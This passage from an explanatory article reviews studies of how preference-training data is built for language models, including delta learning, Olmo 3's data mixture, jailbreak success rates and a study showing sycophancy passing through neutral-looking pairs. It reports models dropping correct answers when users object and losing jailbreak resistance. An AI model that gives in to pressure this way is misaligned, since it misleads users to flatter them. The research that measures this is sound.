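| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 66% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 39% | 29% |

Always choosing GPT-4o's response worked badly. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise the writer rather than what makes a response safe, but they couldn't identify the feature responsible. Attacks succeeded 51 per cent of the time against models trained on a similar dataset in which humans had picked the chosen responses. Matching chosen and rejected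 responses for length, removing formatting marks or matching for relevance left the figure between 49 and 60 per cent.

The case against a judged pool is much weaker. A difference of two or three points means little with 100 test prompts, and by Wang and colleagues' second measure, which looks for keywords in the replies, training on the 11-model pool was at least as safe as training on the model's own responses for all six models. For Mistral 7B v0.3 trained on its own responses, attacks succeeded 3 per cent of the time when judged by GPT-4o and 68 per cent when judged by keywords, so at least one measure is a poor guide to safety. The source of the responses made almost no difference on five general benchmarks.

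### Delta learning

Geng and colleagues propose that the difference between the two responses in a pair matters more than the quality of the chosen one, which developers usually try to make as high as they can. They call this the delta learning hypothesis. A model can improve by learning to prefer a weak response to a weaker one, even if it could have written something better than either.

One experiment demonstrates the idea with a feature that is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three sections to two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Training it to prefer two sections to three lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of sections had almost no effect. The model had learned the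 direction of the difference and gone far beyond both examples. This helps if the preferred response is the more correct one, but training would also exaggerate any other habit that distinguishes it from the rejected response.

In a realistic test, Geng and colleagues replaced the Tülu 3 preference data without using a judge. They kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Before preference training, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, about the same as the 3B model that wrote the chosen responses. It reached 63.4 with the weak pairs and 63.0 with the original Tülu 3 data, which had cost about 10,000 dollars in GPT-4o ratings. When GPT-4o judged the weak pairs, its labels matched the size-based ones 80.5 per cent of the time, and training on its labels gave 62.9. Changing about a fifth of the labels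 had little effect on the average, so training seems to work even with many questionable labels, as long as most of them favor the better response.

A larger gap in model size didn't always help. Training the Tülu model to prefer Qwen 2.5 72B's responses to those of the 32B or 14B version made it worse than before. Geng and colleagues noticed that DPO had lowered the probability of both responses in these pairs. Both were much better than what the Tülu model could write, so the researchers suspect that training taught it to avoid good behaviour.

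They also prove a simple version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, in which each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions and is accurate to the extent that it points towards the truth. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles between the truth and, in turn, the model that supplies the chosen labels, the one that supplies the rejected labels, and the model in training. Training moves the last of these along the difference between the other two. It improves if

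$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s,$$

where $s$ measures how far that difference reinforces the errors the model already makes. Unrelated errors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so $s$ is usually close to zero and even two poor models can teach a better one. The margin shrinks as the model in training improves, though. If $\alpha_c$ exceeds $\alpha_r$ by 0.1, a model with $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ still improves with $s$ up to 0.15, but one with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ only up to 0.045. Real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may be less independent than the proof requires.

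### Where the findings conflict

Curci and colleagues tested delta learning on other models and got a very different result. The table gives the change in average benchmark score after training. The two papers used different benchmarks, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Study | Model in training | One fixed pair of models | Judged pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | +6.2 | +5.8 |
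| Geng and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | +5.0 | +4.8 |
| Curci and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B | −0.1 | +4.8 |

The last figure for a fixed pair is an average over several pairs from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. Curci and colleagues also trained six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Three got worse, and the other three improved much less than with the judged pool, or not at all. When more models wrote the responses, with the larger model's response still used as the chosen one and no judge, most of the trained models recovered part of the lost performance. That supports their explanation that a fixed pair reveals which model wrote each response.

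The two studies ran different experiments. Geng and colleagues got their best results by pairing Qwen 2.5 3B with 1.5B, which may differ more in quality than in style, and by training two models that had been fine-tuned but had no preference training. Most of the models that Curci and colleagues trained were finished assistants, which may have had less to gain, although the judged pool did improve them. Size alone can't explain the conflict, since fixed pairs also failed with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A fixed pair is inexpensive and works very well in some cases but fails in others, and nobody has yet shown how to predict which.

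The safety results conflict less than they seem to. The worst method in Wang and colleagues' study always rejected the response of the model in training, which pushes the model away from its own way of writing. Geng and colleagues' weak pairs contained no responses from the model in training. Even so, the Tülu model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5 with the best weak pairs, and to 87.3 with the original Tülu 3 data. Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B version that wrote the rejected ones. Pairs from two other sets of small models did less damage to safety than the Tülu 3 data did.

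### How Olmo 3 combines the two methods

The Allen Institute for AI used both methods for Olmo 3, a family of open models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team first updated OLMo 2's preference data by using better models to write the responses. This brought no improvement, probably because all the responses were so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. The team then changed its judging method to keep a clear gap between chosen and rejected responses, and the new pairs did significantly better than the old data. It also added pairs made by delta learning, because the two kinds of data improved different benchmarks and worked best together.

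Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, give the composition of the mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model:

- 125,000 pairs with the chosen response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B;
- 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 open models;
- 10,000 pairs from conversations with several turns.

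Both large sets were biased towards long responses before filtering. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one.

Blank and colleagues found that this stage of training also made the model more willing to give up a correct answer. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected to each answer in 11 different ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent afterwards. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the figure to 35 per cent, while the GPT-4.1 pairs alone produced less than half of the full increase. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones, the trained model gave in only 0.6 per cent of the time.

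The training data contained almost nothing like this behaviour. Only 4 per cent of the examples had more than one turn, and only 11 conversations included a user correcting a fact. In those 11, both responses did what the user asked. The tendency seems to have passed through many small differences between two models' ordinary answers, which would explain why removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. Across 15 models trained on different pairs from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, the log ratio of the two response models' rates of giving in explained 76 per cent of the variation among the trained models.

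Blank and colleagues compared two sets of preference data for Tülu 3 8B that used the same prompts. The official data, in which GPT-4o had labelled responses from a varied pool, slightly reduced the model's tendency to give in. When they replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the tendency more than doubled. A developer is unlikely to notice this kind of problem by reading the pairs, but can test the models that will write the responses before generating any data.
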